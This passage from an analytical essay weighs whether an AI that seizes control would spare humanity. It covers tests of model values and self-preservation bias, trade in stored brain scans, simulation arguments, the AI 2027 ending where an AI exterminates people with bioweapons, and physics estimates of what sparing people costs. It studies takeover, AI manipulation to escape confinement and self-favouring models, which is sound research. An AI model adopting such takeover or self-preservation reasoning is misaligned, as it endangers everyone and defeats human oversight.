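Neither Greenblatt nor Levin thinks the difference should change what people do about AI. Christiano likewise considered the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

### What current models show

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, describes experiments on how language models weigh human lives. The models compared outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers and used it to calculate how much of one good the model would exchange for another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued the wellbeing of some AIs above that of some people. According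 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, some models valued their own continued existence more than the wellbeing of certain people.

These results are ugly, but a model can't have an exchange rate for lives unless it gives them some value, so they aren't evidence of indifference. An AI that valued one life at a twentieth of another might still care about both far more than Christiano's argument requires. The preference for AIs over people is more worrying, since after a takeover the AI would be choosing between its own projects and human lives. The rankings also depend on wording, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker when a critic reran the experiment with a different version of the question.

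The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model chooses between two named people when asked questions such as "Who do you care about more?", and the researchers combine thousands of choices into a ranking, much as chess players are ranked from their games. They ask every question in both orders, in case the model favours whichever name comes first. But the ranking does not measure how much a model would give up for the people on it, so a model that cared deeply about everyone could produce the same list as one that cared about nobody. The researchers also drop refusals, so the results leave out cases where a model declines to rank people because it thinks they matter equally.

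A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from survey questions towards observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further and has models perform the tasks they pick. All 20 models tested, from ten companies, had similar preferences among questions and work tasks. This supports Christiano's claim that training leaves models with preferences of many kinds, and it suggests that similar training produces similar preferences. The result does not show that any of these preferences concern human survival.

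Other tests measure what models do when their own survival is at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same decision twice, once as a system about to be replaced and once as its proposed replacement. A model that recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second has favoured itself both times. This happened most when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. Christiano expects slight concern for people to decide close cases, as weak preferences tend to, but the preference in this test is for the model itself.

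*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes models that behaved riskily under threat, including one that managed a company's financial files. The researchers could change how often this behaviour occurred by adjusting a pattern in the model's internal activity that they linked to self-preservation. If developers can adjust that trait, they may also be able to adjust concern for people, though only while they still control the model.

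None of these tests can reproduce the conditions Soares specified, in which an AI is far more capable and has reflected on its goals. A commenter on the *Notes* agreed that language models seem to have a mixture of motives, including kindness towards people, but gave about a 50% chance that an advanced AI would conclude that it should pursue only the strongest one. Its kindness would then have no effect, even if today's tests had measured it correctly. If the AI kept its mixture of motives, weak kindness might be enough to keep people alive, and the evidence from current models would be much more useful.

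## The view that people would be kept as stored brain data

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them if it expected somebody else to give it something in return. When a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* asked where an AI's small motive to keep people alive would come from, Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of the case rested on this kind of trade and 40% on the AI's own preferences, such as kindness.

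But an AI trader doesn't have to keep anyone alive. It could scan people's brains, let the people die and store the data until a buyer turned up. Soares accepts that an otherwise indifferent AI might do this, though he doesn't think it gives people much hope.

### Selling scans to aliens

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. It kills everyone but saves scans of their brains, in case it meets an advanced alien civilisation. The aliens pay for the scans in paperclips, run them, and set aside a small part of their territory for the people to live in. Soares thinks humans might do the same if they had built a friendly AI and came across another AI that had wiped out its makers.

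To make this trade, the AI only has to think that the chance of a sale is worth the effort of scanning people and storing the results. It doesn't have to like people, and it can work out a price after it meets the aliens. Humans have no part in the deal. Soares points out that they would already have lost their lives and their share of the universe, and would be relying on "the competence and compassion of aliens."

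A commenter on the post noted that kind aliens might not be the only customers. Others could have a morality that humans would find frightening, and nobody can say what they would do with the minds. The commenter also thought that kind aliens might want the AI to keep people physically alive instead of storing scans, if they believed that people survive only as long as their bodies do. The AI would have to guess their view long before it met them.

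### Buyers the AI will never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each of which acts on its prediction of the other. Newcomb's problem illustrates this reasoning. A predictor offers you two boxes, one of which holds $1,000. The predictor put $1 million in the other only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, but people who predictably leave the $1,000 tend to get the million. Soares notes that leaving the $1,000 earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

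An AI that reasons this way might spare people because it predicts that a civilisation far away, or in another universe, will make paperclips for AIs that do. Soares disagrees with people who conclude that such AIs would be cooperative by nature and would leave humanity a few stars. He argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills both boxes whatever you do, an agent that reasons this way will take both. Likewise, an AI will take everything unless someone rewards it only for holding back.

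For this reason Soares doubts that people could strike their own bargain while the AI was still locked up. Suppose they look at its code, guess there is a 50% chance that it would share the universe with them, and let it out. They would also have let out an AI that looked the same but meant to cheat, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that shared. The bargain works only if people can tell the two apart, and he thinks that anyone who understood AI minds that well could probably build a friendly one instead. In any case, he expects the AI to hack or manipulate its way out.

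Soares extends this objection even to a bargain for a single star. He thinks a superintelligence could rule out even the tiny chance that the humans could have spotted a cheat. Without that certainty, the AI might find it worthwhile to keep its word, because one star is such a small part of what it could reach. It would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, equivalent to odds of roughly 1 in 40 billion trillion, and could get some of it from scans of the people who made the decision. The objection does not apply to a sale to aliens, who can inspect the scans before they pay.

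On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. One commenter suggested that the buyers could also be humans in branches where alignment succeeded, who would trade with AIs in branches where it failed. Soares replied that these humans would gain nothing by giving up half their universe for paperclips to secure half of another for people, since they could fill their own half with people. They would also struggle to work out which AIs to trade with, because for every branch with an AI that wants paperclips, there may be another with an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. He left open that they might use a few stars to make a mixture of things such AIs could want, in return for an asteroid for humans in many branches, but thought this looked "pretty dicey."

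Another commenter rejected the assumption that one large population is at least as good as two small ones. This person would much rather have a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, loved ones included, than a 1% chance of anything at all and a 99% chance of extinction. Humans with preferences like that might give something up to secure survivors in other branches, much as people buy insurance, but they would still have to work out what the AIs wanted.

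Soares also argues that buying back a universe run by a paperclip maker would be a terrible use of resources. That universe is the most efficient place to make paperclips, while a kind civilisation that wants to create flourishing lives can do so most efficiently in universes that already have friendly AIs. This argument is convincing if the buyer wants half the universe. Another commenter complained that most of the post is about that demand, when Soares needed to refute the claim that an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people. Soares allows by the end of the post that aliens might buy stored minds and give them some resources to live on. He recommends discussing that sale first, because distant buyers add complications without adding much hope.

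### Simulators who reward AIs for sparing people

An AI might also suspect that its world is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it is watching how it treats its makers. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make people happy and plans to do so by forcibly stimulating their brains. If it thought the simulators would switch it off for this, it would have a reason to make people happy without coercion. But an AI whose goals can never be satisfied might act as if its world were real, even if it thinks it is probably in a simulation, because it could gain so much in a real universe.

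Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes deliberately giving AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology and running experiments to test whether they behave better with it. In this worldview, the simulator runs our universe because humanity produces useful training data, and it may end the simulation, along with the AI, if the data stops. Storing brain scans would not satisfy such a simulator, because people in storage produce nothing new. The AI would have to keep humanity active, and Habdank adds that it must not coerce people or make them all alike.

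Without training of that kind, an AI would have to guess what a simulator wanted. Soares sees no particular reason to expect a simulator to reward kindness to humans rather than skill at achieving the AI's own goals, or filling the universe with corkscrews. He also expects an AI to recognise when it is outside any simulation that humans could build, for example by checking whether its surroundings can solve problems that require enormous computing power. That test would not rule out a simulator in a much larger universe, but Soares thinks such simulations probably account for only a small share of the places where we exist.

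Another commenter doubted that aliens would run these simulations for humanity's sake. To keep the AI convinced, they would have to simulate everything it built, including its vast computers, and also reward it. With the same resources, they could usually do more good by simulating a pleasant world for humans.

People could instead promise that, if they ended up in control, they would run many copies of the AI in simulated worlds and reward the copies that spared humanity. The AI could then never be sure that it wasn't one of the copies. Soares works out the AI's payoff if people demand half the universe in return. An AI that refuses gets a whole universe of paperclips, while an AI that agrees gets half a universe plus a reward of perhaps 1% of a universe, for a total of 0.51 universes, so the AI would refuse.

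The same calculation favours agreeing to a smaller request. If sparing people used only a billionth of the AI's resources, agreeing would score about 1.01. That score adds the paperclips from a future in which the AI wins to those from a future in which humans win, so the reward counts for less if humans were never likely to win. Even so, the AI would gain on average by agreeing if it thought humans had more than about a one in ten million chance of winning and believed they would keep their promise. What the AI had to do in return would depend on how the promise was worded. One supporter of such promises wants them to state that merely freezing everyone does not earn the reward.

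Soares thinks threatening to punish the copies would be useless. An AI that gives in to threats attracts more of them, so it does better to ignore them all.

### Keeping what the AI could not remake

An AI would have reason to be cautious even if it had not identified a buyer. Soon after a takeover, it would not know whether it was in a simulation or would ever meet aliens, and if it destroyed humanity without keeping a record, it could not reverse the decision.

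The supporter of promises argued that a young AI should assign at least a 10% chance to being in a simulation and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. In each case, there might be a 10% chance that having preserved humans makes a difference to the AI. The combined chance that it matters is then (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 2%. On this view, the AI spares people to protect itself from a small risk rather than to earn anything. The four inputs are guesses, but even if all of them were far too high, the result would still exceed a billionth.

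The calculation also leaves out the chance that preserving people would harm the AI, for instance because the simulator wanted them gone. It leaves open the form in which the AI should preserve them. A critic replied that the AI could wipe out humanity and keep a few yottabytes of data, or a few hundred terabytes for each person now alive, recording people's genomes and the wiring of their brains. The critic compared this to wiping out bacteria, where a person loses nothing if anything useful the bacteria might provide can be rediscovered.

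The supporter answered that scanning billions of brains would be a large job for a young AI, so it might have to keep people alive until it had more machines. By then it would gain very little by killing them. But the AI would not need to scan anyone at first. The critic pointed out that it could freeze the brains or preserve them chemically, which would be much easier than housing people in space. Caution about irreversible steps therefore gives an AI a reason to keep the information in people's brains, but not necessarily to keep the people alive.

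### Whether buyers would prefer living people

In one of the longest exchanges under the *Notes*, which was about this gap, a commenter agreed that an AI had some reason to keep humanity in case a buyer appeared, but thought that stored minds would be the best form to keep it in. The AI has to decide without knowing who is out there or what they will offer. Some buyers may be curious about humans without caring what happens to them, while others may care about humans but prefer an untouched copy to a population that has spent millions of years in poor conditions. If a buyer wants living people, the AI can run the scans and rebuild the solar system around them. It loses only the buyers who insist that the original solar system should never have stopped, and it may get a better offer because more kinds of buyer are competing.

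The commenter compared the hopeful view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The wager is much less persuasive if there are many possible gods who want different things. The commenter thought trade was at most 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would have said less than 1% without allowing for errors in the reasoning.

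Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans considered about as bad as death. He asked about buyers who would pay the AI not to do such things. Rebuilding people later would not satisfy such a buyer, because the AI would already have done what the buyer was paying it to avoid. Greenblatt also thought that keeping people physically alive would use few extra resources, so a buyer who cared about their wishes would not have to pay much more. He put the chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive at about 75%, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that no other buyer pays more for a different outcome. Because of the second assumption, this estimate leaves out most of what the commenter was worried about.

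The commenter accepted that many buyers might want to help humans, but expected them to do it on their own terms, perhaps by providing "a pretty nice zoo." An alien superintelligence might respect human wishes more the way people respect a tree's than a dog's, in that it could wish humans well without asking for their consent.

Which of them is right depends on which buyers have the most to spend, and nobody has evidence about that. But the argument from flexibility is weaker than it looks, because an AI that keeps people alive can scan them whenever it likes, but once it has killed them, it can never offer buyers people whose lives continued without a break. If the AI learned to scan brains without destroying them, it could keep untouched copies as well as the living people and sell to both kinds of buyer. Doing both would then be the flexible choice, if the extra resources needed were as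 small as Greenblatt believes.

Trade is also less independent of AI kindness than the 60% figure suggests. Greenblatt agreed with the commenter that the two motives are linked. If humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans in this position, that would be evidence against both kind buyers and kind AIs.

### Whether a person in storage is dead

Greenblatt and his critics agree that a person whose scan is never run has died, because their life ends at the moment of scanning, just as it would if the AI had kept no data. Greenblatt expects that an AI would run its uploads, which seems right if the AI is slightly kind. But an AI that keeps scans to trade has no motive to run them before a customer arrives, and it has a reason not to if it expects customers to prefer untouched copies. The trade that Soares finds most plausible could therefore leave people in storage for a very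 long time. Greenblatt's definition of death leaves unclear whether a person counts as dead if their scan is finally run after millions of years.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, includes a takeover that ends with stored brain scans. In this "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which later joins with its Chinese counterpart to build a single AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the AIs that made it, though governments believe it will serve both countries.

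By 2030, the AI's factories and solar panels have spread across the prairies and icecaps, and people are in the way. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival."

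The scenario doesn't mention a buyer, and Agent-4 may keep the scans out of curiosity, since its goals include gaining knowledge and doing research. Greenblatt thinks the AIs could probably have arranged acausal trades before they killed anyone. He also notes that the killing barely improved their chances of taking over, because they had effectively won already. If anyone was offering to trade for living humans, these AIs had the time and security to accept. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say it is quite plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would care about people to some extent, so the ending is one guess among several. They write in another note that because of the scans, "arguably" only a few people actually died.

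By 2035, laboratories, datacentres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, which differ from humans roughly as corgis differ from wolves, sit in something like offices, reading about the AI's work and excitedly approving of it. They are substitutes for the people Agent-4 killed, and they satisfy some of its drives. The scans of those people are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants, and no one has run the scans by the end of the story. The nearest aliens in the story are at least 50 million light years beyond the galaxy. Unless they were already on their way, a ship carrying the scans would need more than 50 million years to reach a customer, even at close to the speed of light.

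## How much an AI saves by converting people and the Earth

Christiano and Greenblatt expect that an AI with slight concern for people would protect them, because sparing them would use so little of its resources. To check this, suppose that an AI has taken over while eight billion people are still alive. It can build a Dyson swarm and send probes to other galaxies, and it wants as much matter and energy as it can ever get. It is patient, so it doesn't mind when it gets them, and it has linear returns, meaning that each extra star is worth as much to it as the one before. The AI could leave people a habitable Earth, move them into shelters, run them as uploads or store their scans. Each option uses some power and matter, and may also delay the start of the AI's expansion.

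### Power for bodies and uploads

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, starting from the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per body, all human bodies together use 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

This estimate counts only the energy in people's food. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, each person needs 10,000 watts of light, and the total for everyone rises to 8 × 10¹³ watts. Supplying shelters with air, water and heating would also take energy. Even if that multiplied the total by a hundred, people would use only about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's output.

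Keeping the Earth habitable takes more sunlight than growing the crops, because most sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and clouds. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 2,000 times what the crops need. This is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, the fraction Yudkowsky uses in his $77 comparison.

Nobody has run an emulation of a human brain, so we can only guess how much power one would use. A living brain uses about 20 watts, and at that rate emulating all eight billion people would take 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, which *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes. If he is right, an upload might in principle need only 20 millionths of a watt, and a car engine could produce enough power for everyone.

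An emulation might also use far more power than a brain, particularly if it had to copy the brain's chemistry in detail. At a megawatt each, uploads would need 100 times as much power as the light for everyone's crops. So uploads would not necessarily use less power than bodies, though even then they would use only about one 50-billionth of the Sun's output.

### Storing everyone's brain data

Stored scans need almost no power, and the storage medium could be very small. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes would hold the connections in one human brain. At that size, scans of eight billion people would take up 8 × 10²³ bytes, or 6.4 × 10²⁴ bits.

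The densest storage medium they consider reasonable is a diamond in which carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms serve as the zeros and ones. A gram would hold 5 × 10²² bits, so everyone's data would fit in about 130 grams. Nobody can make such a diamond today. Researchers have stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, but only about five million bits. At that density, everyone's data would weigh about 11 kilograms.

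Even if a usable scan took 10,000 times as much data, for example to record the chemical state of each synapse, the diamond would weigh only 1.3 tonnes, a negligible amount for an AI that can take a planet apart.

### The computing that people's matter could do

An AI that wants computers might care more about matter than about power. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed at which a kilogram of matter could compute. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

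A real computer is unlikely to come close to this limit. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its own matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion, at around 600 million degrees. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Lloyd calculates that even with one error in ten billion operations, a one-litre machine would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. For ordinary matter, Lloyd's figure is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, assuming about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei that each store one bit and change it 10¹⁵ times a second.

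A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* took the lower figure, 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, as a plausible minimum for what an AI could achieve. The commenter assumed that a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that weight in supplies and surroundings to live in minimal comfort. If converted into computers, those eight tonnes could perform about 10³⁹ operations every second, as many as all the world's present computers would perform in three billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out people surviving in biological bodies.

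The number is enormous, but it is a tiny share of the 2 × 10⁶⁵ operations a second that matter with the mass of the Sun could perform at the same rate. One person displaces about 4 parts in 10²⁷ of that total, and all eight billion people displace about 3 parts in 10¹⁷. These shares depend only on the mass that people use and the mass of the Sun, not on the assumed speed. If the AI could reach Lloyd's ultimate limit, each person would displace five quadrillion times as many operations but the same share of the total.

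*On Eating the Sun* gives a reason to compare people with the Sun's mass rather than its light. By Lloyd's reasoning, a computer's speed depends on the energy it contains, most of which is in its matter. The Sun holds almost all the matter within four light years, and the essay predicts that an advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun into machines, probably within 10,000 years. The Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI that did this would gain very little extra matter by taking the planet too.

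The figure of 10³⁹ operations a second also depends on the AI being able to power those eight tonnes of computers. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If every operation erased a bit, the machines replacing a single person would need about 17 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd notes that computers can avoid this in principle by using only reversible operations, which erase nothing, though in practice any computer would give off some heat. If power were the AI's bottleneck, it would do better to consider other uses for a body's 100 watts, which could power at most 3.5 × 10²² erasures a second. That is about 30 quadrillion times fewer than the number of operations the commenter counted.

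### Leaving sunlight for a moving planet

The swarm would have to let sunlight through to keep the Earth habitable for people. At any moment, the Earth intercepts a fraction (R/2d)² of the Sun's light, where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. This fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the one part in 2.2 billion given above.

But the Earth moves, so a hole that always pointed in the same direction would line up with it for only about seven minutes a year. A permanent opening that worked all year would have to be a ring following the Earth's whole orbit. The ring must be as tall as the Earth looks from the Sun, an angle of 2R/d. A narrow band around the middle of a sphere covers a share of the surface equal to half the band's angular height in radians, so the ring takes up R/d, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. This is one part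 in 23,000, about 94,000 times the share the Earth intercepts at any moment.

This calculation treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the opening has to let through the light that reaches the Earth from every part of the Sun's face. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg put theirs, a ring-shaped opening that left the Earth's sunlight undimmed would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth, and the AI could catch that light with more collectors further out.

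A swarm could avoid a permanent opening if each collector turned edge-on as it crossed between the Sun and the Earth. If outer collectors also caught the light that missed the planet, the loss could fall back towards one part in 2.2 billion. The AI would have to keep this up for as long as it wanted people to have daylight. It would also have to aim the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. If the swarm radiated all the energy it absorbed evenly outwards, the Earth would receive about as much infrared energy as sunlight, which would warm it by roughly 50°C.

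Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm could power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach in six hours at most, if each probe only had to deliver a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. Losing one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight would lengthen the launch by about 10 millionths of a second. The simple ring would add about one second, and the 0.7% ring less than three minutes.

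These delays grow if the payloads are heavier. With 500-tonne payloads, the upper limit Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the slowest launch would take 11,400 years. The simple ring would then add about six months and the wider one about 80 years, so an AI that needed heavy payloads would have much more reason to make its collectors turn.

### Why lost time matters more

Greenblatt argues that sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are already unreachable, even at the speed of light. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. Light reaching us now from that distance has a redshift of about 1.8, which means its wavelength has stretched to 2.8 times the original. *Encyclopedia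 of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same value and adds that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

Measured in today's distances, the limit moves inwards by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The losses for other delays follow from his figures:

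| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ | 15 |
| 31 years | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 90 |

Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, who use a lower estimate of how many galaxies there are, find about 4.1 billion within reach at 99% of light speed and only 116 million at half of light speed. But Ord calculates that the share of reachable galaxies lost to a delay is almost the same at any speed above 2% of light speed.

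Even a month's delay loses far more than people would ever use. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so a month's delay loses at least 17 billion stars, or about two for every person alive. At the higher estimate, it loses about 200 per person. By comparison, Greenblatt thinks the AI could give humanity a whole star after a few decades and hardly notice. A commenter objected that even a tiny share of the total is a great many galaxies. Whether an AI would care about the share or the absolute amount depends on what kind of concern it has for people.

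Sparing people also delays the AI only if it would otherwise have been ready to leave sooner. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes even one part in 5 billion faster. A patient AI might therefore spend years testing its probes, and if its machines moved people into shelters during that time, it might lose no galaxies by sparing them.

An AI that wants to compute as much as possible could wait even longer. In 500 billion years, the universe's background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is today, so by Landauer's principle the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation. Ord warns that hardware may not work in such cold. An AI planning to wait would have little use for extra computing now, but it would still want to reach distant galaxies before the universe's expansion puts them out of reach.

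These losses depend on the universe's expansion continuing to speed up, as it does in the standard model of cosmology. Ord notes some evidence against the model. If the expansion stopped speeding up, there might be no such limit, and a short delay would lose even less.

### How long a habitable Earth would hold up the AI

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for building the swarm hardly needs the Earth. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes collectors that power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that material takes five years to become working collectors, that half of the planet is suitable and that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the surface. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last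 four.

An AI that followed this plan and left the Earth alone would be at most 31 years behind one that wrecked the Earth, and would lose at most six billionths of the reachable galaxies. This upper limit is generous because it assumes that the AI that wrecked the Earth could build its swarm instantly.

The real difference would probably be smaller, because both AIs would start with whatever industry people had built. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to limit its waste heat there. Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm it by roughly 0.7°C. Within that limit, the AI could use about 140 times the power that humanity controls today, which Ord puts at 12 trillion watts. An AI that didn't care about the planet might keep growing on the ground until it used 1,000 times as much power as that, if its machines could survive at nearly 200°C.

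Growing 1,000-fold takes about ten doublings. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to make those doublings in space, so it would lose time only if industry grew more slowly there. In the plan for Mercury, power doubles about every seven months on average. If industry on Earth could double every month, making the ten doublings in space at the Mercury plan's rate would delay the AI by 60 months, and it would lose a billionth of the reachable galaxies. If industry in space doubled every two months, the delay would be ten months. Greenblatt guesses that sparing the Earth would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one, which implies that industry would grow almost as fast in space as on Earth.

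### Whether uploads save much compared with bodies

In the *Notes*, Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads would take perhaps a trillionth. A billionth corresponds to five years of delay, and a trillionth to less than two days. Two days is very little time to find and scan eight billion people, unless the AI already has machines everywhere or can scan people without delaying its other work.

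Greenblatt's comments suggest a much smaller gap between uploads and shelters. A commenter quoted his earlier remark that keeping people physically alive would take between 1 and 1,000 times as many resources as uploading them. The commenter found even the factor of 1,000 surprisingly low, since they were comparing upkeep over many generations with scans that nobody runs. Greenblatt replied that gathering people up would delay the AI about as much whether it uploaded or sheltered them, and the commenter accepted that this delay was the main question.

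The two of them were measuring different things, as the figures for each option show. The delays here are assumptions based on Greenblatt's guesses:

| Option | Power for everyone (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Assumed delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable Earth, turning collectors | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Habitable Earth, simple ring | 1.6 × 10²² | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
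| Shelters, counting light for crops | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Uploads at 20 watts each | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 days to 1 month | 10⁻¹² to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Stored scans | Almost none | Almost none | 2 days to 1 month | 10⁻¹² to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Shelters use 500 times as much power as uploads, which fits the upper part of Greenblatt's range, and scans use almost none. But the Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars the AI could reach, so these differences hardly affect its total power. If gathering people takes a month in each case, the AI loses about the same number of galaxies with shelters, uploads or scans.

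The AI might save some time by freezing everyone's brains and scanning them later, but it could save at most the month's delay, which is 17 trillionths of what it could reach. The gap between options shrinks further if sparing people during the takeover makes the AI less likely to win. Greenblatt notes that the AI would run this risk whether it meant to keep people as bodies or as uploads.

### When the saving becomes large

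The saving is much larger for an AI that wants results soon. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.08% of what it wants, which is 50 million times the loss from galaxies slipping out of reach. Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if a month's delay loses it much more than one part in a million. The loss would reach one part in a million if the AI valued things just 0.0012% less for each year of waiting, and most people are far more impatient than that. An AI with the 1% rate would hardly care about other galaxies anyway, since anything 2,300 years away would be worth only a ten-billionth as much to it as the same thing now.

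Rivals can make even a patient AI hurry. If two AIs are equally strong and both double their industry every month, the one that pauses for a month to shelter people ends up half the size of the other. If they double every seven months, it ends up about 9% smaller. Either gap could decide a war. A month's delay could also matter in space. If two AIs launch equally fast probes a month apart, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, the AI that waited could lose every galaxy that both wanted.

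*On Eating the Sun* suggests that if the AIs coordinated instead of racing, they might avoid steps that are hard to reverse, though it still predicts they would use up the Sun. A race might also end once one AI wins or the strongest agree to cooperate, but people could already be dead by then.

The saving is also large at the start, when the Earth is the AI's only industrial base. The energy in everyone's food equals about 7% of the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls today. Growing all that food under lamps would take almost seven times those 12 trillion watts, so at first the AI could keep everyone alive only by leaving a lot of farmland alone.

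Living things would also be much more valuable as fuel at this stage. Soares roughly estimates in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere holds enough energy to run today's civilisation for nearly 400 years.

The same is true of building materials. At the commenter's estimate of eight tonnes per person, shelters and supplies for everyone would weigh 64 billion tonnes. Supplying that much would be an immense project for an AI with only today's factories and mines, but in the last four years of dismantling Mercury, its machines would move about that much every fortieth of a second.

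This early period might be short. If the AI's power supply doubled every month, the energy in everyone's food would fall from 7% of that supply to less than a billionth in a little over two years. But the AI must decide whether to keep feeding people during those two years, when it has the most to gain by stopping.

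## Whether slight concern pays for even a tiny cost

Even a billionth of everything an AI could reach would be about 20 galaxies, since Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accused Greenblatt of "a fallacy in going from 'slight caring' to 'slight percentage of resources allocated.'" The commenter pointed out that even a single galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, and that an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer the stars.

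Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault hides this difficulty. For Arnault, $77 is both a tiny share of his wealth and a small amount, because another $77 would get him hardly anything he wants. The same share of the reachable galaxies is nine galaxies, and an AI with a use for every galaxy would lose nine galaxies' worth of whatever it wanted.

### One choice, three AIs

Suppose three AIs each have R = 20 billion galaxies within reach. Each can kill people and lose nothing, or shelter them, which delays its probes by about four months and puts one galaxy out of reach (c = 1). The AIs differ only in how they value people and galaxies.

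The "tithing" AI reserves a fixed share, f, of its resources for people. If f is a billionth, that share is 20 galaxies, and sheltering people takes only one.

The "pricing" AI values people at a fixed amount, V, and values each additional galaxy equally. A reader of the *Notes* imagines such an AI, which would rather lose eight million stars than kill everyone. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a galaxy, which is too little to stop the AI from killing everyone. Soares applies the same kind of test in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says people are safe if the AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build from their bodies.

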